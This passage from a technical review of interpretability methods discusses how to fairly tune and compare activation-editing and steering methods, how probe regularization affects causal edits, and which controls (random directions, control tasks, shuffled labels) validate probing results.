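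The overall score also depends on a choice of weights, with one third for the concept and two thirds for the two measures of damage together.

### One strength for all items, or one for each?

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) did badly in this benchmark. An SAE is a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large collection. Researchers call these directions features and label them afterwards, usually by looking at which texts activate them. They hope that each feature corresponds to one concept and can be used to steer it.

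Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that the original benchmark underrated SAEs. They don't expect all features to need the same strength, so they tune each one separately, trying 20 values from 100 to 575 on 20 instructions. In each round of a repeated cross-validation, they choose the strength using 15 instructions and score it on the other five. With this tuning, SAEs performed about as well as LoRA, a lightweight form of fine-tuning. In the original benchmark, LoRA had scored 0.60 and 0.58 at the two layers of Gemma-2-9B, and SAEs 0.19 and 0.14.

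Wu and colleagues say they chose the strength separately for every concept in the original benchmark, although Jørgensen and Hansen write that it used one strength for all features. If Wu and colleagues are right, individual tuning isn't new here and probably doesn't explain the improvement. The number of instructions used to choose the strength did increase from five to 15, which should make a poor choice less likely.

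The two studies also differed in several other ways, including the layers they used. Jørgensen and Hansen set a feature's activation to a fixed value, while Wu and colleagues added a multiple of its direction. The labels came from tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and the method kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags.

Jørgensen and Hansen also tested a baseline that helps to separate these causes, using 100 randomly chosen features with the original labels. The scores were close to those in the original benchmark. If they tuned the strength in the same way for these features, better tuning accounts for little of the improvement, and most of it must come from better features and labels.

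Another problem with the LoRA comparison is that LoRA's scores come from the original concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels than on the old ones, perhaps because the new labels are simpler, so LoRA might score higher on them too. SAEs can clearly steer better than the original benchmark suggested, but we can't tell whether they match LoRA until someone tests both on the same concepts.

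In subject-verb agreement, the strength needed can also differ between sentences. A steering vector with a single coefficient shifts the subject coordinate by the same amount in every sentence. To end at −2, a sentence that starts at 1 needs a shift of −3, while one that starts at 3 needs a shift of −5. A single coefficient therefore moves the first sentence too far or the second not far enough.

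Tuning the strength for each sentence on that sentence's own validation score would be unfair, because the tuning would use the answer the method is supposed to produce. Instead, the method can compute the strength from the activation, for example by stopping once the interventional probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.95. We then tune this threshold on other sentences. If only one method can adjust its strength to each sentence, that is a real difference between the methods, but the experimenter should mention it. Giving both methods the same kind of stopping rule would show how much of any advantage comes from the edit itself.

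### Faults in tuning and how to avoid them

Choosing the strength on the same items used for the final score is a common mistake. The best of many noisy scores is usually too high, because it was selected partly by luck. Canby and colleagues do not describe a separate set of sentences for choosing strength, so they probably used the test set. Their test set is large enough that this hardly matters. FGSM's reliability has a standard error of 0.0017, and selecting the best of 29 settings can inflate it by at most about two standard errors, or 0.0035, while AlterRep's reliability is 0.28 higher than FGSM's. Only the gap between AutoAttack and PGD, 0.0044, is small enough to be in doubt.

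Choosing a factor and scoring it on the same five instructions could inflate a method's score considerably. Suppose that the scores of individual answers in the steering benchmark have a standard deviation of 0.5. The average of five then has a standard error of 0.22, and choosing the best of 14 factors can add as much as 0.38, which is more than the entire score of steering with the difference of averages. Prompting has no factor to select, so its score would not be inflated. The benchmark prevents this bias by using separate instructions for evaluation, but with only five instructions for choosing the factor, a method is still likely to end up with one that isn't its best.

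Testing on new sentences may not be enough if the same validation probe is used both to choose the strength and to compute the final score, because a setting could score highest as a result of that probe's mistakes. Training a second validation probe for the final measurement takes little compute. The same concern applies when language models are used as judges. Jørgensen and Hansen found answers that matched the concept, or nearly did, but received a concept score of 0.

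Researchers' own decisions also need to be tested on held-out data, because repeated adjustments by hand can overfit as easily as an automatic search. Jørgensen and Hansen developed their method on one layer and seven of eleven Stack Exchange sites, then also tested it on a second layer and the remaining four sites.

It is harder to notice when methods get unequal numbers of tuning trials. Khorasani and colleagues list up to nine combinations of radius and number of steps for PGD, but two settings for AlterRep and one for HDMI. They describe these as the tuned values in the text and as the range used in the table's caption, so a reader can't tell how many settings they tried for each method. A method with more trials has more chances to find a good setting, but also to score well by luck.

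Giving every method the same number of trials helps, but the ranking can still depend on that number. Suppose we have tried N settings of a method and sorted their scores from lowest to highest, v₁ to v_N. If we draw n of them at random, allowing repeats, the expected best score is

Σ vᵢ · [(i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ]

The expression in square brackets is the probability that the i-th score is the best one drawn. In an invented example with five settings per method, method A scores 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.80, and method B scores 0.50, 0.52, 0.55, 0.58 and 0.60.

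| Number of trials | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method A, expected best | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Method B, expected best | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

Method B is better with a budget of one or two trials, and method A is better with more. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) recommended reporting results this way, as a function of the tuning budget. The calculation assumes random draws, so it suits a random search over several settings better than a systematic sweep of one strength. For a single setting such as ε, the complete curve is more informative.

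If the best setting is the smallest or largest one tried, the true optimum may lie outside the grid. The radii that Canby and colleagues tried avoid this problem, since the best one, 0.112, has 16 smaller values and 12 larger ones. Up to 0.2, each radius is about 21% larger than the last. They don't list the values of α they tried for AlterRep, but its completeness was still perfect at the best one, so they should have tried smaller values until reliability fell.

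A grid of steering factors can also miss the right range for one method. Wu and colleagues include a supervised steering vector that scored only 0.026. The vector was trained to be added to the activation with a multiplier of 1, but in the evaluation they multiply it by the steering factor and the concept's largest activation, as they do for vectors of length 1. It's possible that none of the 14 factors gave a strength close to the one used in training. Including the original multiplier would be an easy way to check.

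Researchers should recheck the secondary settings whenever they change the main one. For example, if PGD's step size is always a tenth of the radius, 40 steps can cover four times the radius, however large it is. The best setting for one layer may also be wrong for another. Canby and colleagues found that the selectivity of the gradient methods drops at smaller radii in BERT's later layers than in its earlier ones, and they rightly chose a new radius for each layer.

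Retraining a probe with another random seed can also change the edit. If this typically changed reliability by 0.02, AutoAttack and PGD would be indistinguishable, but AlterRep would still be far more reliable than either. An experimenter should therefore retrain the probes several times, choose the strength again each time, and report the spread of the final scores. Reusing the strength from the first seed would favour methods whose best strength varies little between seeds.

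Finally, intervention strength should not be chosen by how much it changes the model's output. On BERT, the gradient methods can lower agreement accuracy about as much as AlterRep, but only at radii larger than their most reliable ones, where they do more damage to the neighbour's number. Someone who chose the radius with the largest effect would therefore mistake this damage for evidence that BERT uses subject number.

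### A procedure for a fair comparison

The following procedure is written for subject-verb agreement, but it works for other properties with known values.

1. Write down the conclusion that the experiment is meant to test, and decide whether an incomplete edit or a damaging one would threaten it more. Choose a minimum completeness, a limit on damage or a set of weights accordingly.
2. Fix the model, layer, token position and list of non-target properties for all methods. Compare removal methods with each other and counterfactual methods with each other before ranking them together.
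3. Divide the sentences into four parts: one for training interventional probes, one for validation probes, one for choosing settings and one for the final test. Keep near-copies of a sentence in the same part.
4. Train two sets of validation probes, one for tuning and one for the final scores. Check their accuracy on unedited activations.
5. Give each method the same number of trials, including trials for secondary settings and for the penalty used in fitting the probe. Also record the computing time, because one trial of AutoAttack can cost far more than one of FGSM.
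6. Start each grid with an edit that does almost nothing. Space radii and multipliers by a constant ratio, and continue until completeness has levelled off or selectivity has collapsed. If the best setting is at the edge, extend the grid for that method and give the others the same number of extra trials.
7. Plot completeness against selectivity on the tuning sentences, and choose the final settings by the rule from step 1. When several settings are practically tied, take the weakest.
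8. Run the chosen settings once on the test sentences, along with random edits of the same size. Measure the effect on the verb only now.
9. Repeat steps 4 to 8 with at least five random seeds. Compare methods on the same sentences and seeds, and calculate the uncertainty of their difference, since separate error bars ignore what the runs have in common.
10. Run the rest of each grid on the test sentences too, without changing the chosen settings, and draw the trade-off curves with their uncertainty. If one curve dominates, say so. If they cross, give the range in which each method is better.

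The publication should report the scores at every setting in the complete grids, including settings that failed. It should also state how many trials each method had, which data were used to choose the settings, and which values were chosen for each seed and layer. It should give the size of the edits, both as total length and as the largest change in one coordinate, and the typical size of unedited activations in that layer. The most useful file to release is a table with one row for each combination of sentence, method, setting and seed, containing the validation probes' probabilities before and after the edit and the model's scores for both verb forms. Anyone who prefers different weights can then choose new settings from the tuning rows and recalculate the ranking without running the model again.

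## How do choices in fitting the probe change the causal result?

Most of the methods above take an edit's direction from a probe, and tuning the edit's strength doesn't help if that direction is wrong. Researchers usually fit the probe to predict the property as accurately as possible. But Emneby and colleagues found that, in both networks they studied, edits based on the most accurate probe had almost no effect.

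### Why an unpenalized probe favours directions that hardly vary

The argument is about regression probes, which are trained to predict a number, such as a birth year, by minimizing the squared error. It uses each activation's coordinates along the principal components, which are perpendicular directions chosen so that these coordinates are uncorrelated across the dataset. Activations vary a lot along the first few components and hardly at all along the last ones.

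Let zᵢⱼ be the coordinate of example j along component i, and fⱼ the value to predict, with all averages subtracted. The probe chooses its weights to minimize

Σⱼ (Σᵢ wᵢzᵢⱼ − fⱼ)² + λ Σᵢ wᵢ²

Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, the cross terms cancel, and we can find each weight separately by minimizing Σⱼ (wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw². Setting the derivative to zero and dividing by the number of examples n gives

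w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the component's covariance with the target and σ² is its variance. With λ = 0 this is ordinary least squares (OLS), and with a positive λ it is ridge regression.

A component that barely varies needs a large weight to affect the prediction, so OLS divides its covariance with the target by its variance, σ². Even if the component is irrelevant, chance produces a sample covariance of about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the standard deviation of the target. Dividing by σ² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. With a penalty λ, the divisor can't fall below λ/n, so the weight shrinks as σ approaches zero.

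An invented example with 1,000 examples and σ_f = 1 shows the size of the effect.

| | Loud component | Quiet component |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 4 | 0.0001 |
| Covariance with the target | 1 | 0.00032 (chance) |
| Weight with λ = 0 | 0.25 | 3.2 |
| Weight with λ = 100 | 0.24 | 0.0032 |

Without a penalty (λ = 0), the quiet component has 13 times the weight of the loud one. It varies so little that it still contributes only about a sixteenth as much to the predictions, and the probe predicts well. But an edit along the probe's direction changes each component in proportion to its weight. Suppose we try to move an activation from 2 to −2 on the loud component by copying another input's value along this direction. With λ = 0, the loud component only moves to 1.98, while the quiet one moves by 31 of its standard deviations. With λ = 100, the loud component ends at −2.

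### The two testbeds

To judge an edit by its outcome, we have to know what the output should be. The first testbed uses Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three hidden states. It moves randomly between these states and emits a symbol at each step. From the symbols so far, we can calculate the exact probabilities of the hidden states, which together form the belief state, and of the next symbol.

Shai and others had earlier trained a four-layer transformer on such sequences and found that linear probes recover the belief state almost perfectly. Emneby and colleagues used each probe to edit the activation toward a chosen belief, then compared the network's output with the correct probabilities for that belief. They did this for 496 target beliefs from each of three starting points.

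In the second testbed, Llama-2-7B completes "{name} was born in 19", and the score is the average decade it predicts, from 0 to 9. Emneby and colleagues edited the layer 8 activation at the last token of the name in 8,000 such prompts, replacing one person's value along the probe's direction with another person's. The second person's birth decade is then the correct answer.

In both testbeds, the intervention loss is the mean squared difference between the edited output and the correct one. For comparison, DAS was also trained on such swaps.

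| Testbed | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3 | OLS | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
| Mess3 | Ridge, λ = 0.1 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Mess3 | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | OLS | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge, λ = 10,000 | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
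| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

On Llama, the OLS probe has the lowest probe loss, but its intervention loss is the same as with no edit. Ridge and DAS roughly halve the intervention loss, but this is still far from full control, since a loss of 7.1 means a typical error of 2.7 decades. For comparison, if births were spread evenly over the century, an edit that always moved the answer to the middle would have a loss of 8.25.

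The angles are the more striking result, because two random directions in a space with 4,096 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of perpendicular, so directions 26° apart are very close. Emneby and colleagues fitted the ridge probe without intervention data and used intervention outcomes only to pick λ from about a dozen values.

On Llama, as the ridge penalty λ grows, the ridge direction turns toward the DAS direction and then away again, and the intervention loss falls and then rises. With a very large λ, each principal component's weight becomes proportional to its covariance with birth year. Llama's first principal component has a variance of 25,570, so chance alone gives it a covariance of about 1.8 with birth year. A component with a variance of 4 can't have a covariance above 2 even if it predicts birth year perfectly. A very large penalty therefore probably lets noise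 from the highest-variance component back into the ridge direction.

### How far the result reaches

This workshop paper's main results use no train/test split, and the penalty was chosen because it scored best on the same measure that the table reports. The ridge scores may therefore be slightly too good, though choosing from a dozen penalties can't plausibly explain a fall from 13.7 to 7.1. The paper tests one large model and one property, and it does not measure what else the edits change.

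An ordinary validation set would have shown that the OLS probe on Llama was overfit. With 4,096 weights and 8,000 prompts, OLS would explain about half the variance of even a random target. When Emneby and colleagues held out 20% of the prompts, the OLS probe's loss rose from 0.05 on the training prompts to 0.38 on the held-out prompts, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On Mess3, however, a validation set would have favored the wrong probe, because the OLS probe's held-out loss was about a tenth of the ridge probe's.

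The paper doesn't report the intervention loss for a penalty chosen by held-out accuracy, which is the most important comparison in practice because careful researchers already choose penalties that way. For example, *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for fitting logistic probes, uses validation accuracy to choose both the penalty and the best layer. On Llama, we therefore know that some penalty is much better than none, but not how much better it is to choose the penalty by intervention loss than by held-out accuracy.

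Rounding error may also contribute to the Mess3 result. A single direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸ accounts for 91.5% of the OLS probe's squared weight. The activations come from the network's final LayerNorm, which keeps the average of the coordinates constant. If Emneby and colleagues took the activations after that step, one direction is constant by design, and the probe put most of its weight on rounding noise. A numerical cutoff for tiny variances would remove that direction.

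The OLS direction is also inert only within its natural range. On Llama, activations vary about 13 times less along it than along the ridge direction, so the swaps are about 13 times shorter. A longer edit might have changed the output, but it would have produced values that never occur in real activations. Emneby and colleagues used DAS to search the 100 components with the largest OLS weights, and found no direction that changed the predicted decade.

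### When the probe picks up a second property

A penalty deals with noise, but a probe can also go wrong because two properties are correlated. Kumar and colleagues also analysed how such a probe affects an edit. In the toy example, a single projection along w = (0.8, 0.6) makes each coordinate depend on both the subject's number and the neighbour's. Later rounds of INLP can't separate the two properties again and can only remove more, until little of either is left.

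To test this, Kumar and colleagues needed a model that definitely doesn't use the property. One of their tasks was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another. In the usual dataset, contradictions often contain words such as "no" or "never", so a classifier can learn to rely on negation. They trained theirs only on examples without negation words, so it couldn't learn to do this. They then used INLP to erase negation and kept the classifier frozen. Erasing something that a classifier doesn't use should leave its accuracy unchanged.

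One experiment varied how often the task label and the label for the property to erase agreed in the data for INLP's probes, from 50% (no correlation) upward. The classifier still worked after erasure at 50%, but it ended up guessing at random at every higher level. On two Twitter tasks, where the properties to erase were the author's gender and race, accuracy fell below 60%. In each case where accuracy fell, someone doing amnesic probing would have concluded that the classifier relied on the erased property.

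Stopping early didn't solve the problem. In a synthetic task, the classifier had to detect number words, and the property to erase was sentence length. When the two labels agreed 80% of the time, accuracy first dropped in round 27, a natural place to stop. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, although the classifier had ignored length at the start.

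The contradiction task is an extreme case, however, because with uncorrelated labels a probe could not find negation in those activations at all. INLP could therefore erase only the correlated task information. BERT's activations, by contrast, do encode the grammatical number of both nouns.

Canby and colleagues reply that earlier critiques showed these failures only for linear concept removal, and only where the aim was to stop a model from being fine-tuned to use the property. Causal probing, by contrast, examines what a model already does. The point about fine-tuning doesn't fit the main experiments by Kumar and colleagues, which used a frozen classifier. The point about linear removal is closer to the truth, although Kumar and colleagues also found that adversarial removal, which retrains the network against a probe, failed.

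The argument is about the probe, so it should apply to any edit that a contaminated probe produces. Canby and colleagues have good evidence on how much the contamination matters in practice. They left the correlation between the two nouns in the data for their interventional probes, yet PGD still reached a reliability of 0.98 on GPT-2's last layer. Because reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and selectivity, selectivity must have been at least 0.96. The problem looks much more serious on BERT, where the same method had a selectivity of only 0.39.

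A stronger penalty can make the probe pick up more of a correlated feature, such as the number of a neighbouring noun. In the toy example, the first coordinate determines the subject's number exactly, so OLS finds the right direction, (1, 0). A very strong penalty moves the probe toward the difference between the two class averages, (4, 0.3), which is about 4° off. If the activation encoded the neighbour's number eight times as strongly, the error would be 31°. Training on sentences where the two numbers are independent removes this error. A probe meant for editing therefore needs balanced data as well as a penalty.

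### Classifier weights or a difference of averages?

As the penalty λ grows very large, the probe's direction approaches that of the covariances between the activations and the property. For a property with two values, these covariances are proportional to the difference between the average activations for each value, which is the direction that Mean Projection and the usual steering vectors use. OLS is at the other end of the range, where λ is zero.

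Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the two kinds of direction in image classifiers. They inserted artificial concepts into pictures, such as a timestamp on photographs of skin lesions, and measured how the activation changed when the same picture was run with and without the concept. The difference of averages was closer to the direction of this change than the weights of a linear classifier were, in all 13 convolutional layers of one network and on all three datasets, although the classifier's weights were better at separating pictures with the concept from pictures without it.

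A classifier's weights can differ from the concept's direction because they also cancel unrelated variation. If an unrelated feature adds noise along that direction, training can tilt the weights to subtract the noise. The tilt improves predictions but isn't part of the concept. Rescaling the activations before training reduced the error without eliminating it.

In language models, the two directions are often nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares them for compassion and honesty in a Llama and a Qwen model. The average cosine similarity was 0.94 or higher in three of the four cases (an angle of at most about 20°). For honesty in Qwen, where the two groups of activations overlap more, it was 0.80 (about 37°).

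The paper suggests that logistic regression may be preferable in such cases because it finds the direction that best separates the groups. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes the same advantage. This helps with detection, but the results of Pahde and colleagues suggest that it can hurt editing. The steering benchmark discussed earlier supports this, since the two directions detected concepts equally well but the difference of averages steered more than twice as well.

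The difference of averages always includes any property correlated with the target, but it is a good default when the data is balanced, partly because it has nothing to tune. For birth years in Llama, however, an intermediate penalty worked better than a very large one, so a few intermediate values are worth trying.

### Linear or neural, and how large?

Canby and colleagues give the broadest evidence on probe type. The table shows the best reliability of AlterRep and FGSM in the last layer.

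| | BERT | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1.4B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep (linear probes) | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| FGSM (neural probe) | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The neural probe does better by wide margins in four of the five models. But the two methods also differ in how they turn a probe into an edit. Running FGSM on both linear and neural probes would separate the effect of the probe from the effect of the edit, but Canby and colleagues ran it only on neural probes.

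The linear probes may also have been at a disadvantage. Canby and colleagues searched 36 combinations of depth, width and learning rate for the neural probes, but only four learning rates for the linear ones, and they list no regularization penalty for either. However, they kept the version of each probe with the highest validation accuracy. Gradient descent learns high-variance directions before low-variance ones, so stopping early works somewhat like a penalty. Their linear probes were therefore probably not as bad as OLS. Nobody seems to have tested whether a penalty would improve AlterRep.

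All of these settings were chosen by validation accuracy. FGSM uses only the probe's gradient, and two neural probes with the same accuracy can have quite different gradients, so accuracy is even less informative about edits from neural probes than about edits from linear ones. Small changes that don't affect the model can more easily change a larger probe's prediction, but a larger probe can also follow a curved boundary that a smaller one would miss. Which effect is stronger has to be measured for each model and layer.

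### The layer where a probe reads best

Intervening at the layer with the highest probe accuracy may have little effect on a model's behavior. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports an example from chain-of-thought reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. A logistic probe for whether an error carries through the reasoning was most accurate at layer 21. At strengths from −10 to 10, steering along the probe's weights at that layer changed the error rate no more than steering in a random direction. With 66 examples of each type at each strength, the experiment could have missed a small effect but not a large one.

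*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* also tried the other layers without success. Nearly all the examples in that test were of one type, and the error rate was 0% throughout, so the test could not show whether an edit reduces errors.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, found the layer by intervening instead. In models trained on both text and images, they subtracted the average activation for images from the average for text, then removed the resulting direction while the models solved text-only problems. In Chameleon-7B, removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on a navigation task by 27.6 points and raised accuracy on true-or-false logic by 5.6. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect.

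The best layer was very different in other models. It was between layers 3 and 8 in three sizes of Qwen3-VL, but layer 27 in Liquid, a text model later trained to process images. Zhang and colleagues link this difference to where visual information enters each model. A layer that works in one model is therefore a poor guess for another, even for the same property.

Where the direction is computed also matters. In Chameleon-7B, a direction taken from the input embeddings worked. In Emu3, the same method had no useful effect, and Zhang and colleagues had to compute a new direction from each layer's activations. In two other models, which have separate pathways for understanding and for generating images, removing a single direction from the generation pathway selectively harmed spatial reasoning. Removing directions found in the understanding pathway did not, even though probes could decode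 spatial information there.

Sometimes no choice of layer or position yields a direction that consistently has the intended effect. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on an arithmetic puzzle that requires trying out moves and backtracking. By the end of a solution, a linear probe distinguished correct from incorrect solutions with an AUROC of about 0.94, meaning that it ranked a random correct solution above a random incorrect one about 94% of the time. They searched for a direction that would improve the model's reasoning, using probes, differences of averages and vectors optimized directly for correct answers, at several token positions and in all the model's components. None of these directions improved it consistently.

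Vectors optimized directly on the outcome failed too, which makes a bad fit a less likely explanation for the probes' failure. It is more likely that adding one fixed vector can't make this model reason better, even when its activations clearly show that it has gone wrong.

### What to select by intervention outcome

The evidence supports choosing the penalty, the probe type and size, and the layer and position by the effects of the resulting edits. Probe accuracy is still useful for discarding probes that can't detect the property at all. Accuracy and realistic probabilities still matter most for validation probes, because those probes only read activations.

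We can select by two kinds of outcome, which need different data. The first is completeness and selectivity, as measured by the validation probes. This requires sentences labeled for the target property and for every property the edit should leave alone, with enough sentences to balance the labels. It works even when we don't know whether the model uses the target property.

The second way to choose a probe is by how its edits change the model's output. This requires pairs of inputs with a known correct answer for each swap, such as "The boy with the keys" and "The boys with the keys". Emneby and colleagues chose λ this way, which was reasonable because earlier work had already shown that Llama uses a linear direction for birth year. But if the question is whether BERT uses subject number at all, choosing the probe that changes the verb most often would assume the answer. We could instead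 choose λ on one behaviour and test on another, for example by choosing it with "opens" and "open" and then testing whether the same edit also turns "himself" into "themselves".

The number of pairs limits how small a difference between probes we can detect. If an edit succeeds on 70% of 400 pairs, that rate has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, which is precise enough to reject a probe like OLS but not to separate two neighbouring penalties. Searching over many layers and positions requires more pairs, plus separate ones for the final score. Zhang and colleagues checked their choice of how much of a direction to remove by using 125 examples to choose the amount and another 125 to evaluate it.

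Anyone with such pairs could train DAS on them without a probe. But on Llama, DAS fits 4,096 numbers to the outcomes, while choosing a ridge penalty fits only one. With a few hundred pairs, a ridge probe is therefore much less likely than DAS to fit chance patterns in the data. On birth years, DAS improved on no edit by roughly 7 points, and the ridge probe did only 0.7 points worse.

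## What controls and test cases with known answers are available?

Choosing a probe by the outcome of its edits only works if we know what the outcome should be, and for a real language model we usually don't. Researchers can add controls, which repeat the experiment without the supposed cause, or test methods on data and models where they already know the right result.

### Random directions

Suppose an edit along the direction found by a probe for subject number lowers BERT's agreement accuracy by ten points. Other edits of the same size might lower it as much, so the usual control repeats the edit along many random directions. If the random edits lower accuracy as much, the experiment gives no reason to think that subject number matters.

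Two steering vectors are the same size if they have the same length, but the size of a projection is less clear. Removing r random directions out of d removes r/d of the activation's squared length on average, so removing 26 random directions out of 768 removes about 3.4%. The 26 directions that INLP finds may hold far more than that. Matching the rank therefore controls for the number of dimensions removed, but not for how far the activation moves.

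Zhang and colleagues controlled for both in Chameleon-7B, the text-and-image model discussed earlier. They removed the direction that separates text from images in layers 0 to 7, and measured how much more accuracy fell on a navigation task than on true-or-false logic. They then repeated the test with 20 random directions, scaling each edit to move the activation as far as the original edit did. The real direction produced a gap of 15.2 points. The random directions produced an average gap of −1.9 points, with a standard deviation of 3.6, and none came close to 15.2.

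The number of random directions limits how strong this evidence can be. If none of N random directions matches the real one, the smallest p-value we can claim without further assumptions is 1/(N + 1). That is 0.048 for 20 directions and 0.01 for 101, but 0.17 for the five directions that Zhang and colleagues tried on one of their Qwen models. They report a p-value below 0.0001 for Chameleon-7B by assuming that the effects of random directions follow a bell curve.

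Random directions also showed that one result in the same study was weak. Removing the text–image direction at layer 5 lowered navigation performance by 13.2 points, and adding it back at layer 6 recovered 8.0 of them. However, 22 random directions of the same length recovered 6.8 points on average, with a standard deviation of 6.8, so the recovery doesn't show that the edit restored the missing information. Zhang and colleagues accept that the recovery isn't specific to their direction.

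Random directions are a weak control, however, because most of them point where activations hardly vary. A stricter control applies the same fitting procedure to meaningless groups. We could split the sentences into two groups at random, subtract one group's average activation from the other's, and edit along the result. Chance differences are largest where activations vary most, so this direction tends to be one along which an edit can seriously disrupt the model. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) takes a related precaution when switching off or amplifying internal features. It chooses its control features at random from those active on the input, since switching off an inactive feature would change nothing. The random edits had no effect.

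Another safeguard is to count only the predicted change. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* replaced the last token's activation in one story prompt with the last token's activation from another, to make the model introduce the second story's animal. The animal changed in up to 30% of cases, but it became the intended animal in fewer than 10%. Counting every change as a success would have overstated the effect at least threefold where the animal changed most often.

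### Giving the erased property back

Amnesic probing has two controls. The first removes the same number of directions, chosen at random. The second gives the true labels back to the model and retrains its final part. If accuracy stays low, the missing labels can't explain the whole drop. This second control revealed the collateral damage from erasing dependency labels.

A full recovery is weaker evidence than a failed one, because retraining can teach the model to make better use of whatever survived the edit, and the labels can substitute for correlated properties. In the agreement data, for example, a plural subject makes a plural neighbour more likely, so labels for the subject's number also help to predict the neighbour's. The control therefore catches large collateral damage but can miss damage to a property that the labels help to predict.

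### Arbitrary labels and other controls for probes

A probe can score well because it has memorized its training data. Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks in 2019 to detect this. In the agreement data, we would toss a coin to label each noun A or B, and the noun would keep that label in every sentence. For example, "boy" might get A and "key" B. The labels are random, so a probe can only predict them by memorizing each noun's label.

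If a probe predicts subject number with 99% accuracy and the arbitrary labels with 95%, its success with number doesn't show much about how BERT organizes grammar. If it predicts the arbitrary labels with only 60% accuracy, memorization is a poor explanation for its success with number. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity, which is unrelated to the selectivity of an edit. Their control helps show whether the probe's accuracy comes from memorization, but it can't show whether the model uses the property.

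Shuffled labels are a different control. Each sentence gets its own random label, so even a probe that memorizes the training data perfectly should score at chance on new sentences. A score above chance means that information has leaked from the training data into the test data, or that the code has a bug.

Even a probe that passes both controls may only be detecting the words in the prompt. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studies AI agents that must decide whether to act on a request or ask for clarification. Linear probes on the activation just before this decision predicted it with an AUROC of about 1.0 in every model family that qualified. But on Qwen models, a classifier using only the words of the prompt and simple facts about the request reached 0.93 to 0.99. The paper therefore relies on interventions, not its probe results, as evidence.

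In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), probes with shuffled labels stay near chance, and the real probes beat a text-based classifier in most layers of Llama-3.1-8B and two Qwen3 models.

A probe can also reach the right answer by elimination. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) tested whether a model's activations encode the path that the model did not take in a small symbolic world. A probe that can identify the chosen path may infer the other one, even if the activations contain nothing else about it. Sion therefore built pairs of worlds with the same choice and the same candidates, and checked that the candidates' internal representations were bit-for-bit identical. The paired worlds differed in which of the unchosen candidates led onward and in some other rules in the prompt. A probe that relies only on the unchanged information must give the same answer in both worlds,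 so it can be right at most half the time.

The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is compatible with guessing (p = 0.18), although the positive controls had passed. Sion points out that the failure of one kind of probe doesn't show that the model lacks the information.

Paired data also needs its own baseline. A probe that guesses independently in each world gets both right 25% of the time, but one that always gives opposite answers in the two worlds, without knowing which is which, gets both right 50% of the time. Sion found this problem in simulations and changed the test before collecting the data.

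### Chameleon and BAGEL

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of Chameleon-7B and BAGEL shows why a probe needs to be paired with an intervention. BAGEL has separate pathways for understanding and generating images. In each model, they trained probes to distinguish navigation prompts from logic prompts, then removed the direction that separates text from images. The table compares Chameleon's layer 5 with the last layers of BAGEL's understanding pathway.

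| | Chameleon-7B | BAGEL, understanding pathway |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a probe on the whole activation | 100% | at least 99.9% |
| Accuracy of a probe on the one direction | 100% | 73% |
| Extra loss on navigation after removing it | 33.2 points | −7.3 points |
| Comparison | none of 101 random directions matched it | not significantly different from zero |

Probes on the whole activation look equally good in Chameleon and BAGEL, and BAGEL's one-direction probe is clearly better than probes on random directions. But removing the direction harms navigation in particular only in Chameleon. In BAGEL, it harms the logic tasks slightly more than navigation.

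The weaker edit on BAGEL, which removed only 30% of the activation's component along the direction, doesn't explain the null result, because removing 50% gave a gap of −10.9 points. Removing 16 dimensions lowered accuracy more on the control tasks (32.3 points) than on the spatial ones (19.7 points). The null result applies only to the understanding pathway. In BAGEL's generation pathway, removing a single direction produced a gap of 16.8 points, and none of 22 random directions produced a gap that large.

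In both models, the whole activation separates navigation prompts from logic prompts with near-perfect accuracy, but this is weak evidence about reasoning because the prompts use different words. Navigation prompts contain words such as "left" and "forward", while logic prompts contain "True" and "False". In Qwen3-VL-8B, even random directions separated the two kinds of prompt with 82.5% accuracy on average, while the direction with a strong effect on spatial reasoning separated them with only 54% accuracy.

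Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained probes on navigation prompts alone, to predict whether the final position lies ahead of the start or behind it. Always guessing the more common answer would be right 67% of the time. The probes reached 84% in Chameleon-7B and 82.5% in BAGEL, so both models seem to encode something about the route. In the other eight models, however, the probes did best at the earliest layer, before the network has done much computation. In those models at least, the probes may be picking up how often words such as "forward" and "backward" occur. A classifier trained on word counts would be a useful check.

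### Datasets in which properties vary separately

Controls can expose a false conclusion, but they don't provide the right answer. To create test cases with known answers, researchers build pairs of inputs that differ in one known property and specify how the output should change when an edit transfers that property from one input to the other.

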